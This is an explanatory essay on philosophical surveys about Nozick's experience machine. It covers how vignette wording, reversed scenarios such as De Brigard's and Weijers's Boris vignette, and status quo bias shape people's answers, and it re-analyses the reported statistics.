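# Experience machine surveys: how to measure whether people would accept engineered experiences

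## The experience machine and what surveys about it measure

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives a person any experience they want while they float in a tank, unaware that none of it is happening. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in "The Experience Machine", a short section of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and asked readers whether they would plug in. He expected them to refuse, and he took the refusal to show that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The machine is the extreme case of engineered experience, meaning experience that a device, drug or software system produces by design.

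For decades philosophers relied on their own and their students' reactions to the story. Since about 2010, researchers have presented it to survey respondents as a vignette, a short written scenario followed by a question. The answers depend a good deal on the details of the story and on what the researcher asks.

### Nozick's two versions

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain so that a person thinks and feels that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether to plug in for life, with a break every two years. The person picks two years of experiences from a library that businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives, then spends ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank choosing the next two years. Nozick also tells readers to set aside three objections. Nobody has to stay out to look after others, because everyone can plug in. Readers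 can ignore the question of who services the machines. And a few moments of distress beforehand should count for little against a lifetime of bliss.

Fifteen years later, Nozick rewrote the story in *The Examined Life*. The new version drops the breaks. A person can programme a day, a year or a whole life, but Nozick insists that the question is about entering for life, not for a trial. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now provide the machines, whereas the earlier text gave no hint of the operators' motives. An optional random device can add some uncertainty.

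Commentators sometimes describe the change as a move from a two-year stay to a permanent one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* does. This is slightly imprecise, because the 1974 question already includes "for life"; Nozick removed the breaks every two years. The difference matters when writing a vignette, because those breaks can affect people's answers. When the philosopher Dan Weijers later tested the 1974 wording, some people refused because they thought getting out every two years would be depressing. They were objecting to the schedule, not to the experiences being unreal. Making the aliens trustworthy removes another such reason to refuse, since even someone who cared only about pleasure would have reason to stay out if they suspected the operators.

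### Why Nozick thought people would refuse

In 1974, Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging into the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, and often they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick called someone who has spent years in a tank an "indeterminate blob" because there is no fact about whether they are brave or kind. Third, the machine confines people to a man-made world, where they have no contact with anything deeper than what people can build.

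He then imagined better machines to test whether these were the only reasons. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. A result machine would produce in the world whatever their own efforts would have produced. Nozick thought readers would still hold back. He suggested that people may want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them. Contact with reality here means actually doing, having and knowing things, rather than only seeming to. Because this combines several things, a refusal alone does not show which of them the respondent minded losing.

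In the 1989 text, Nozick adds a case without a machine. Few parents would want their child to have a life whose satisfactions all rested on undetected deceptions, with critics who only pretend to admire the child's work and a spouse who has secret affairs. He also considers a tank that everyone shares, in which each person receives a matching piece of the same illusion. He finds this less objectionable than a solitary illusion, but still objectionable. He does not condemn every use of the machine, because a short spell might teach a person something or give pleasures that are quite acceptable in limited doses.

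### Hedonism and the argument from refusal

Nozick's target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Philosophers use the term "prudential value" for what is good for that person, to distinguish it from what is morally right. A hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves someone's life, as long as it does so through the pleasure it brings.

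The experience machine challenges any theory on which well-being consists wholly of mental states, not only hedonism. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, calls this kind of theory experientialism. One traditional objection to hedonism was that it left out some valuable mental states. Sigmund Freud, in his last illness, chose pain with a clear head over dulled comfort, and a critic might conclude that clear thinking, like pleasure, contributes to well-being. But Nozick's machine can supply clear thinking too, so if a life in it still lacks something, the missing thing is not an experience.

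Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the objection against hedonism to two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be, since the machine is designed to offer the best run of experiences available. It follows that hedonism is false. Many philosophers took this to settle the question. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), names Shelly Kagan, Richard Kraut, Will Kymlicka and L. W. Sumner among those who stated or implied that the machine refutes hedonism outright.

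The argument then depends on how anyone knows that plugging in would not be best. People's choices don't settle this directly. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, include among the cruder arguments one that runs as follows: if hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect; the vast majority would not; therefore hedonism is false. This argument is valid, but its first premise is a problem because hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, and it predicts what they will choose only if they choose solely with their own good in view.

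People plainly value things other than their own well-being. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The soldier values their lives above his own well-being, and people admire the act because it is a sacrifice. Kawall also describes a stamp collector who values the stamps themselves rather than the feeling of owning them, though the hobby may improve his life only through the pleasure and patience it gives him. What someone values can therefore differ from what makes their life go well. Hawkins says she would refuse the machine because entering it means never learning what becomes of the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her.

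Another deductive shortcut is to conclude that reality is valuable from the fact that most people value it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this moves from a fact about people to a claim about what they ought to value. Most people value wealth, for example, but nobody is mistaken merely because they don't care about it.

The more careful argument is an inference to the best explanation: one observes something, asks what would best explain it, and accepts that explanation until a better one turns up. Weijers and Vanessa Schouten laid it out premise by premise in 2013, and Weijers and Nicholls reproduce it. Slightly compressed, it runs:

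1. Judged purely by how it feels, a machine life would be much better than a life in reality. (The story stipulates this.)
2. Told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people report that they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of these reports is that reality matters to people in itself, and not only as a means to something else.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them is that reality has prudential value of its own.
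5. If hedonism is true, nothing has such value except the felt quality of pleasure and pain.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that hedonism is false, but this is not proved, and the argument holds only as long as no rival explanation does better. Researchers can therefore use surveys to test it. They can check whether most people do report preferring reality. They can also test the explanation by changing a detail that ought not to matter to someone who cares about reality and seeing whether the answers change. If the answers change a lot, something other than concern for reality was driving them.

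No survey can establish the fourth premise, that what people care about is good for them. One objection to it draws on theories about where human values come from. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who prized honesty and real accomplishment fared better than those who did not, so their descendants would value reality whether or not it benefits them. Bramble asks in return which intuitions about well-being we could still trust if we accepted such explanations, since a theory of well-being has to start from some. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism without decisively ruling it out, which is about as much as an argument of this form could show.

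### Four questions a survey might be asking

In a single paragraph in 1974, Nozick asks whether you *should* plug in and whether you *would*, without separating the two questions. A survey that copies the paragraph has the same ambiguity. A researcher might also want to know at least two other things, so the same vignette could end in any of the following ways.

| What the researcher measures | Closing question | What else can drive the answer |
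|---|---|---|
| A prediction of one's own choice | "If someone offered you this machine tomorrow, would you connect for the rest of your life?" | Fear, habit, distrust of the operators, curiosity about the real world |
| Advice on what to do | "Taking everything into account, should you connect?" | Duties to others, and any other reason besides one's own good |
| A judgement of which life is better for someone | "A lived in the machine with very positive experiences; B lived in reality with slightly positive ones. From 1 to 10, how good was each life for the person living it?" | Moral admiration for B |
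| A moral judgement | "Would it be morally wrong to connect?" | Views about self-indulgence, or about what people owe the world |

A nurse with two young children might predict that she would refuse to connect to the machine because the tank frightens her. She might also think that she should refuse, and that connecting would be wrong, because her children need her. She may still judge that the machine life would be better *for her* than her current life. These answers do not conflict, and a convinced hedonist could give all of them. Only her judgement about which life is better for her bears directly on hedonism, but a survey that asked "would you connect?" would have counted her refusal as evidence against hedonism.

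Bramble defends Nozick on this point. On his reading, Nozick asks "would you plug in?" only to get readers to see that plugging in would not be best for someone, and a researcher can drop that question and ask directly whether plugging in would be best for someone. Nozick's 1989 text supports this reading. In it, he denies that failing to give people what they desire is what makes the machine defective, and he maintains that people desire a connection with reality because that connection is important.

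Fred Feldman reads Nozick differently. In *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), a chapter Bramble discusses, Feldman observes that the 1974 passage never mentions welfare or value and is almost entirely about what matters to us. If Feldman is right about that passage, a survey of what people want is a good test of Nozick's claim, but the claim is psychological and hedonists can ignore it.

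Hawkins argues that it would be circular to keep the "would you" question and discard answers that rest on the wrong sort of reason. To separate self-interested reasons from the rest, a researcher would already need to know what is in a person's interest, which is the question in dispute. Hawkins and Lin both recommend the safer approach of removing the choice and asking about lives that other people have already finished living. The rating question in the table follows a design by Weijers and Nicholls, who favour a scale because it lets respondents score the lives as equal without encouraging noncommittal answers.

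Even when asked about a finished life, a respondent may give B a higher score out of respect for someone who faced the world, and it is an open question how well people can judge well-being alone. Still, a narrower question helps. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) narrowed a question in political philosophy in a similar way. Someone asked to weigh total welfare against equality may have no idea what to say, so Rawls proposed asking instead whether it would be rational, from the standpoint of a person in a particular social position, to prefer one arrangement to another. People still answer by intuition, but the question is narrow enough for them to have some confidence in their answer.

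A survey vignette also needs to specify the life that the machine is being compared with. Hedonism implies that machine life is the best life, or ties for best, so a person can reject hedonism and still think quite well of the machine. Hawkins reports that her students often protest that the answer depends on the alternative, and that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum with little hope of anything better. She thinks the protest is reasonable but doesn't defend hedonism. Anyone who ranks a good real life above the machine and a wretched real life below it has already rejected hedonism. If a vignette leaves the alternative vague, some respondents will picture a hard life and say "yes" while others picture a comfortable one and say "no", so the total will mean very little.

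### Considered preferences

Even when a question is well chosen, the answers may not reflect considered preferences. Some respondents skim the story, some never accept that the machine works perfectly, and some would answer differently if they read the story again. A considered preference is one a person holds after understanding the options, accepting the stated facts and having a chance to revise their answer.

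Part of this idea comes from Rawls, who built his theory of justice around what he called considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that would account for them, and revises the judgements or the principles until they fit together. The starting judgements count as evidence, but any of them can be revised. An answer to a vignette should be treated the same way, as evidence about what a person values that the person may later withdraw.

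The other part comes from philosophers who define a person's good as what that person would want if they knew enough. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, as Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every relevant piece of information that could affect the desire, drawing on logic, current science and publicly available evidence. On Peter Railton's account, which Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is what he would want *himself* to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts while Railton requires full information, and that only Railton's version depends on desires about what to desire.

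The extra layer answers the standing objection that a fully informed version of someone would be a very different person, with abilities and experiences the actual person lacks. If a labourer with little schooling mastered mathematics, he might long to work on a hard theorem, but it doesn't follow that working on it would be good for him as he is. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's actual circumstances, rather than what it would want for its own life. This reply handles the case well but remains disputed. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) is a recent attack on it.

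Surveys fall far short of either ideal, because no respondent has lived in an experience machine and a few minutes with a vignette is not cognitive psychotherapy. "Considered" is therefore a matter of degree, and the definition above deliberately sets a low standard that a researcher can check.

An answer that changes after reflection is not necessarily a better one. Nozick worried in 1989 about readers whose first impulse was to refuse the machine, but who then talked themselves into it by reasoning that only experiences could matter. He thought they had used the theory to decide the case that was meant to test it. Weijers and Nicholls add that people often use deliberate reasoning to justify a gut feeling, and find it hard to tell when they are doing so. The second answer is the one to keep if a respondent switches because they had misread the story, but Nozick would keep the first if they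 switch because they remembered which theory they are supposed to hold.

The difference between what people do and what they would want on reflection also matters for engagement-optimising systems. These are software products, such as social media feeds or companion chatbots, that developers tune to increase how much or how often people use them. Use can rise even if people would not, on reflection, want to spend their time that way.

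## Reversing the choice to test attachment to one's present life

Nozick asks people to compare the life they already have with one they would have to move into. Someone might refuse the machine only because they don't want to give up the life they know. To check for this, a researcher can ask respondents to imagine that their present life is already taking place in the machine and to decide whether to leave. People who care about contact with reality should want to leave, while people who prefer the life they are used to should want to stay.

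### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias is a preference for an option simply because it is the current one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes several of the experiments behind the idea. In one, students were given either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random and could then swap. About half should have received the gift they liked less, but roughly 90% kept what they had. In a survey of California electricity customers, about 60% of those with reliable power wanted to keep their current mix of reliability and price, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Customers with unreliable power were just as likely to want to keep theirs.

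An experiment by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser is the closest model for a survey about the experience machine. They asked people to choose among the same options for investing an inheritance. Some people read only that they had inherited money, while others read that much of it was already in one of the investments. An investment was much more popular when much of the money was already in it.

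Part of the explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers puts the ratio at about two to one. Entering Nozick's machine means losing everything familiar, so even a much better life might not feel like enough to make up for it.

Bostrom and Ord call a preference for the status quo a bias only when it is a mistake. They point out that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and that keeping a mug for that reason is not irrational. This caution applies even more to the experience machine, since people have had years to grow fond of their lives.

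Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks whether a preference for the status quo has a good reason behind it. Their example is human intelligence. If someone thinks raising it would have bad consequences overall, we ask whether lowering it would be better. If they think that would be bad too, they are committed to the view that people are now at about the best level, where any small change makes things worse. Few levels can have that property, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one did. They need to explain why it does, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

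A preference for the status quo sometimes has a good explanation. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch, because switching would cost so much. A change may also risk serious harm for little likely gain. Failing the reversal test is therefore a reason to suspect irrationality but does not prove it.

The experience machine doesn't fit this test well, because there is no quantity to raise or lower. Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, comes closer. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and that everyone takes a gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to clear, so people will become cleverer than ever. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. But then it is hard to see why they should have objected to the gene therapy if there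 had never been any poison. Like a reversed machine scenario, the double reversal test changes the status quo to see whether people's judgements change with it.

### Kolber's question and De Brigard's study

Adam Kolber proposed such a reversal in 1994, twelve years before Bostrom and Ord's paper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked whether you would get off an experience machine you were already connected to. The choice is still between more pleasure and contact with reality, so if people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should get off Kolber's.

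In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) put a version of this question to students. He had noticed that his own students often refused Nozick's machine for reasons that had little to do with whether the experiences were real. Some doubted that a computer could predict everything they wanted, and some didn't want to go in without their friends. One argued that the machine could not surprise users, because they would have chosen every experience in advance.

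*A Response to The Experience Machine*, an undergraduate essay (Ross, 2022), quotes De Brigard's vignette at length. On a Saturday morning, Mr Smith, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses, rings your doorbell and tells you that neurophysiologists have mistakenly connected your brain to an experience machine meant for someone else. He says everything you have experienced so far comes from a program designed to please you, and even the unpleasant parts were there to prepare you for greater pleasures. You can stay connected, in which case his colleagues will erase your memory of the conversation, or you can go back to your real life.

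One group of students read only this. De Brigard told a second group that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) gives the group size as 24. The students were undergraduates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them philosophy students, but The Chronicle of Higher Education's report on the study quotes a description of them as having "no previous exposure to philosophy".

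| Life outside the machine | Chose to leave | Students | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 3 of 24 | 4% to 31% |
| Not described | 54% | 13 of 24 | 35% to 72% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 12 of 24 | 31% to 69% |

De Brigard was surprised that the Monaco life attracted no more people than an undescribed one. He therefore retested the undescribed version with a final sentence warning readers that their life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far". This time 59% chose to stay. No whole number of people out of 24 gives 59%, so this group must have been a different size.

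Writers who cite the study often give only the 13%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine and doesn't mention the prison. This makes the effect of reversing the choice look far bigger than it was, since a person can care about reality and still not want to spend their life in a maximum-security prison. The version that leaves the outside life undescribed is the fairest comparison with Nozick's story, and slightly more than half of the students given that version chose reality.

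### How much 24 answers can show

With only 24 people in a group, chance has a large effect on the percentages. If exactly half of all students like these would leave the machine, a group of 24 would contain 12 leavers on average, but many groups would have 10 or 15. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n the number of people. For a proportion of one half and 24 people, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24), or about 0.10. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure between about 30% and 70%. For the prison group, this formula gives an impossible lower limit below zero, so the intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which is more accurate.

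The difference between the prison and the undescribed life is 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 61. If the description made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about once in 200 studies, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups. The gap between the prison and Monaco is 37.5 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in 90 studies.

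The difference between Monaco and the undescribed life amounts to one student, which is too small to support a conclusion. The data are compatible with the Monaco life attracting anywhere from about 30 percentage points fewer people than the undescribed one to about 22 points more, so they don't show whether the offer of wealth made any difference. The fall from 54% to 41% when De Brigard stressed how different the outside life would be is also weak evidence, because a 13-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance only with more than 100 people in each group.

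The 41% has some independent support, however. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, compares De Brigard's result with that of a similar vignette, which Basil Smith tested in 2011 on a more varied group of people in two countries. In Smith's group, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, against De Brigard's 59%. Smith put more emphasis on having to start life anew, which may account for much of the difference. It seems fairly safe to say that many people, not just one set of American undergraduates, would stay when the alternative is real but unfamiliar.

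It is harder to say how much the reversal changed people's answers, because De Brigard never tested Nozick's original story. Weijers later tested it with first-year students, and 66 out of 79 (84%) preferred reality, compared with 54% in De Brigard's survey. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that gap, but the surveys used different students and conditions, and Weijers warns that nobody can say how much of the gap is due to those differences. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found 71% in favour of reality with a shorter version of Nozick's story, which is just inside the interval around De Brigard's 54%. The reversal probably lowered the share who chose reality, but the drop could be anything from small to very large.

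### Whether people value their present life, real or not

De Brigard concluded that people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine is poor evidence that they value reality, since an aversion to leaving their present life would explain it just as well. He also drew the stronger conclusion that people do have this aversion, whether their present life is real or virtual.

The study's clearest difference, that many more people left the machine for an undescribed life than for a prison, gives little support to the bolder conclusion. All three groups imagined a life in the machine as the status quo, so attachment to the status quo can't explain the difference. The groups differed in how good the outside life sounded. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, takes this as evidence that many people weigh pleasure against contact with reality. On this view, contact with reality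 is good for a person in itself, but a large enough difference in pleasure outweighs it. Someone who holds this view will stay in the machine to avoid prison, as a hedonist would, but may leave for a comfortable life.

Rowland's explanation works less well for Monaco. The artist's life is real and sounds pleasant, so anyone who values reality, pleasure or both seems to have good reason to leave. But half of the students stayed. Attachment to their present life would explain this. So would a suspicion that wealth doesn't make people happy for long, or trust in a machine designed to please them. They may also have stayed because they didn't want to lose the people they loved, which a later section discusses.

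Reversing the choice also doesn't remove status quo bias. Weijers and Rowland both point out that the bias, which favours reality in Nozick's story, favours the machine in De Brigard's. The 13 students who chose to leave for an undescribed life therefore did so despite any attachment to their present one. If the bias were equally strong in both directions and nothing else differed between the surveys, about 69% would prefer reality without it, halfway between Weijers's 84% and De Brigard's 54%. Those assumptions are too generous to make the figure reliable, but it shows that a majority could still prefer reality even if status quo bias is strong. A better approach is to give neither option the advantage, as Weijers tried to do with a character who has spent half his life in the machine and half outside.

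The reversal also changes respondents' other reasons for choosing. People who hear about Nozick's machine tend to worry that it will break down, even when the story rules this out. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers notes that this worry should fade when the machine has already been running for the respondent's whole life. Some people who would have refused Nozick's machine out of distrust might therefore stay in De Brigard's, even if they have no attachment to the status quo. The outside world becomes the risky option, especially when Mr Smith doesn't describe it. And since the neurophysiologists meant the machine for someone else, a scrupulous respondent might leave to avoid taking that person's place.

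Weijers's own reversed scenario, the Trip to Reality, removes some of the uncertainty. A philosopher at a conference learns that he is in an experience machine and swallows a pill that lets him see the real world before he chooses between the two. The real world is much like the life he knows, but a little duller. Most of his friends and family are in machines of their own or never existed, and his real father isn't the man he knew as Dad. Weijers reports that dramatically more people choose the machine in this scenario than in Nozick's, though he gives no figures. He accepts that risk and family ties affect the answers, but replies that both are aspects of the status quo because they concern what people already have and know. That is a very broad use of the term. A person who returns to the machine for his family isn't obviously making the kind of mistake Bostrom and Ord had in mind.

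Another difficulty is that respondents may not believe they are in a machine. A student who reads about Mr Smith in a classroom knows that no such man has come to her door. When she answers that she would stay, she may be picturing the life she has, with a sister and friends she takes to be real. De Brigard would then count her as someone who doesn't mind living in a simulation, when she was in fact holding on to reality. This failure to accept what the vignette stipulates is called imaginative resistance. Smith went further and argued that no survey respondent can think like someone who really faces such a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people may judge more rationally from a distance. That may be so, but distance doesn't help if they are judging a different scenario from the one in the vignette.

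People who keep their present life because they are attached to it may not be making a mistake. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends this attachment in some cases. He builds on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In Nebel's example, the biblical Job loses his children and later has ten more, but he still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones, however wonderful the new ones are. Nebel also argues that people would often still prefer the status quo if they were better informed. If he is right, a survey designed to remove all influence of this attachment may exclude something people value on reflection.

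Weijers welcomes the idea that staying in the machine might be rational, since it suggests that reality isn't what matters. But the idea hardly supports hedonism. A hedonist has to say that swapping one's life for a more pleasant one always makes a person better off. Someone who turns down a happier life because they want to keep their present one disagrees with the hedonist as much as Nozick does.

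De Brigard (2025) restates his position in stronger terms in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He again uses the reversed scenario to argue that psychological biases, including risk aversion and status quo bias, explain why people refuse the machine. He also points out that many users find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online world where people meet and build things through on-screen characters. This is useful evidence that people can care about what they do in an artificial setting. But users of Second Life know that it is a simulation, can log off whenever they like, and spend much of their time with other real people. None of this is true of a person in Nozick's tank. Someone could value a friendship made in Second Life because the friend is a real person.

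## Adding hardship, unpredictability and an even starting point

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers reported a "stranger no-status-quo" scenario meant to give neither reality nor the machine the advantage of familiarity. It was also meant to address a separate complaint, that a life of engineered experiences would be too smooth and predictable to be worth living.

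The stranger, Boris, has just found out that he has spent half his time in a real life and half in a machine life, because someone has been switching him between them without his noticing. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his worst ones in reality. The switching is about to stop, and Boris must spend the rest of his life in one or the other. Respondents tick the option they think would be best for him and briefly explain why. Rowland reprints the full text, and almost every clause is meant to avoid some objection to Nozick's version.

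### What each clause is for

Boris has spent half his time in the machine and half in reality, so neither option simply continues the life he already has. The halves are equal only in time, however, because nearly all his good experiences happened in the machine. His history also doesn't remove the respondent's own attachments, because she still believes she is living in reality. Weijers addresses this by making the person choosing and the person affected different people, and by stating that Boris's life will be very different from the respondent's current life whatever Boris decides.

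Choosing for a stranger is supposed to make people more rational because detachment is thought to improve judgment. Detachment plausibly reduces the influence of fear of the device or dread of leaving one's own family, but it is less clear that it makes people more rational about values. Someone who would never take a day off for a cold may tell a colleague to stay in bed without necessarily being more rational about the colleague. She may hold herself to a stricter standard, or care less about the colleague's case. Weijers also wrote versions about a cousin and a friend. In the friend version, he specified that the respondent would never tell the friend her opinion, presumably so that she wouldn't worry about talking him into something.

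The respondent must also imagine having "had a go" in a machine before and remembering what it was like. This is an odd request, since the respondent has had no such experience, but it fits Weijers's account of how people react to stories. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, he describes intuition as a fast, unconscious comparison between a new situation and past experience. If a story lacks detail, the mind fills the gaps from the most similar real experience. He thinks this is why people still worry about breakdowns that the story rules out. He even says that people's intuitions cannot leave out their families, even when they are told to ignore them.

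If he is right, the weakest part of his vignette is the last paragraph, where he tells respondents to assume that the machines always work perfectly and to ignore the effects on family, friends, dependents and society. An imagined memory of a pleasant visit might calm people more than a bare assurance, but nobody has checked whether it works.

The respondent remembers an unpredictable rollercoaster ride of remarkable experiences. This detail is meant to counter the belief that life in the machine would hold no surprises, which De Brigard had heard from one of his students. When Weijers tested Nozick's story, some people gave similar reasons for refusing. He classed these reasons as imaginative resistance, because the experiences would have seemed unpredictable and surprising to the person having them.

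Nozick anticipated this difficulty in his 1989 text, where he gives the machine an optional random device "upon which various preselected alternatives can depend". The user chooses the alternatives in advance, and the device selects among them at random.

Someone might want life in the machine to surprise them, or they might want their future there to be open. Nozick's machine already makes users forget plugging in, so events can surprise them even if every minute is fixed in advance, just as a film surprises someone who hasn't seen it. Boredom was therefore never much of a threat. The random device adds an open future, which matters to people who mind living out a script, however gripping it feels. Weijers's word "unpredictable" could mean either surprising or open. His rollercoaster also promises thrills, which makes the machine more attractive to some respondents and less attractive to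 those who dislike rollercoasters.

The next clause adds that in the machine you still felt as if you made autonomous decisions and occasionally faced tough situations, such as striving for goals and feeling grief, "although you didn't really do these things". This is meant partly to counter the view, which Kraut (2024) attributes to Nozick, that people in the machine are "merely passive consumers of experience", and partly to address readers who think a life without setbacks would be shallow.

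People who defend reality often conflate it with hardship. The New Statesman (2025) retells Nozick's lesson as a preference for a real marriage with problems over a perfect simulated one. A reader who agrees may care that the spouse exists, or may find the thought of a marriage without quarrels unbearable. If the simulated marriage has quarrels too, anyone who still prefers the real one probably cares that the spouse exists.

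Whichever option he picks, Boris will forget making the choice and believe that he is in reality. This deals with the worry that knowing the truth would spoil the pleasure, and because it applies to both options, the forgetting doesn't count against the machine in particular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Belshaw's objection that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd. To prevent that, the machine might have to erase so much that it is no longer clear the same person is inside. Boris's history weakens this objection somewhat, because he has been going in and out for years without noticing and is apparently still Boris.

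Weijers also makes two smaller changes. He stipulates that Boris will live equally long either way, in case people suspect that a body in a tank would not last. He also removes the tank and electrodes so that they can't put people off.

Finally, Weijers asks what would be the best thing for Boris to do *for himself*, which makes this a question about prudential value.

All these clauses make the vignette long, which can confuse readers. About 14% of the people who read about Boris gave uninformative explanations, close to the share for Nozick's story. Weijers takes this as a sign that the new text is not much harder to follow.

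### From 16% to 55%

Weijers handed out his survey on 15 August 2012 in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student answered only one of seven scenarios. Because the groups came from the same classes on the same day, they are much easier to compare with each other than De Brigard's students are with those in another study. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

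Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 story, 13 (16%) accepted the machine. Of those who read about Boris, 54.5% chose the machine for him. Rowland says this second group had 82 people, but no whole number out of 82 comes to 54.5%. Weijers's own notes give 77, and 42 out of 77 is 54.5%, so 82 looks like a mistake.

The 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 43% to 65%, so the result doesn't establish that most such students favour the machine, though writers who cite the study sometimes describe it as a small majority. If exactly half of all such students favoured the machine, about half of all samples of 77 would land at least this far from an even split. But the increase from 16% is 38 percentage points, with an interval of about 23 to 51, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 studies.

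The argument against hedonism assumes that the *vast majority* of reasonable people report preferring reality, so it doesn't matter much to the argument whether more than half chose the machine. Weijers and Nicholls hold that this premise is false when researchers use clean scenarios, and the data on Boris support them. Even at the bottom of the interval, where 43% choose the machine for him, only 57% of such students would prefer reality, which is well short of a vast majority.

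Hedonists still have something to explain, though. Thirty-five of the 77 students chose reality for Boris, even though they had read that experiences in the machine were vastly more enjoyable and Weijers had asked them only about Boris's own good. Some may have misread the story or distrusted the machine, but that probably doesn't explain all 35. Students' written reasons can help identify these cases. Weijers reasonably concludes only that the new scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that make well-being a matter of mental states.

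### How much each change contributed

Weijers tested two versions between Nozick's story and the full Boris vignette. In Self, respondents consider a permanent place in his redesigned machine for themselves. In Stranger, Boris receives the same kind of offer but has no history of switching. The no-status-quo version adds that history. The acceptance rate rises with each change.

Weijers reported in the slides for a 2018 talk, and again in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), that redesigning the machine added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and the even starting point added another 12.

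The p-values given for the two 12-point steps, 0.035 and 0.025, are too low for separate groups of about 80 people. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. With groups of that size, a rise from 32% to 44%, or from 44% to 56%, gives a p-value of about 0.08 on a one-tailed Fisher's exact test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and about 0.16 on a two-tailed test, which counts differences in both directions. Even with the one-tailed test, Weijers would have needed roughly 125 people in each group to get 0.035 and roughly 150 to get 0.025.

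The 12-point gap on the slides comes not from the 2012 survey but from an earlier version, as the label "2011/2014" suggests. Weijers ran that version in 2011 on first-year philosophy and business students in Wellington. The machine was chosen by 75 of 124 people (60%) in the no-status-quo version and 45 of 93 (48%) in the Stranger version. But the paper gives the one-tailed p-value for this gap as 0.051. Since 0.025 is half of that, Weijers may have halved a figure that was already one-tailed.

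The 2012 results look quite different. The paper's notes give a one-tailed p-value of 0.015 for Stranger against Self. They also give 0.008, which fits Self against Nozick's story, and 0.457, which fits the no-status-quo version against Stranger. These values allow rough estimates of the percentages who chose the machine. If the Stranger group was the one with 82 people, as seems likely, then 43 of them (52%) choosing the machine gives 0.457 almost exactly. The other values then imply that about 34% of the Self group chose it.

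| Change | Gain on the slides | p on the slides | Gain in 2012 (partly reconstructed) | One-tailed p in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's story to Self | 16 points | 0.004 | about 18 points | 0.008 |
| Self to Stranger | 12 points | 0.035 | about 18 points | 0.015 |
| Stranger to no-status-quo | 12 points | 0.025 | about 2 points | 0.457 |
| Nozick's story to no-status-quo | 40 points | below 0.001 | 38 points | not needed: far below 0.001 |

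If this reconstruction is right, the even starting point, which gives the scenario its name, made almost no difference in 2012. The two runs combined give an estimated gain of about 8 points for the machine, with an interval from −2 to 18. An even starting point may well make people more willing to accept the machine, but the surveys don't establish this. Redesigning the machine and choosing for someone else had clearer effects, and both would still be significant at the 0.05 level on a two-tailed test.

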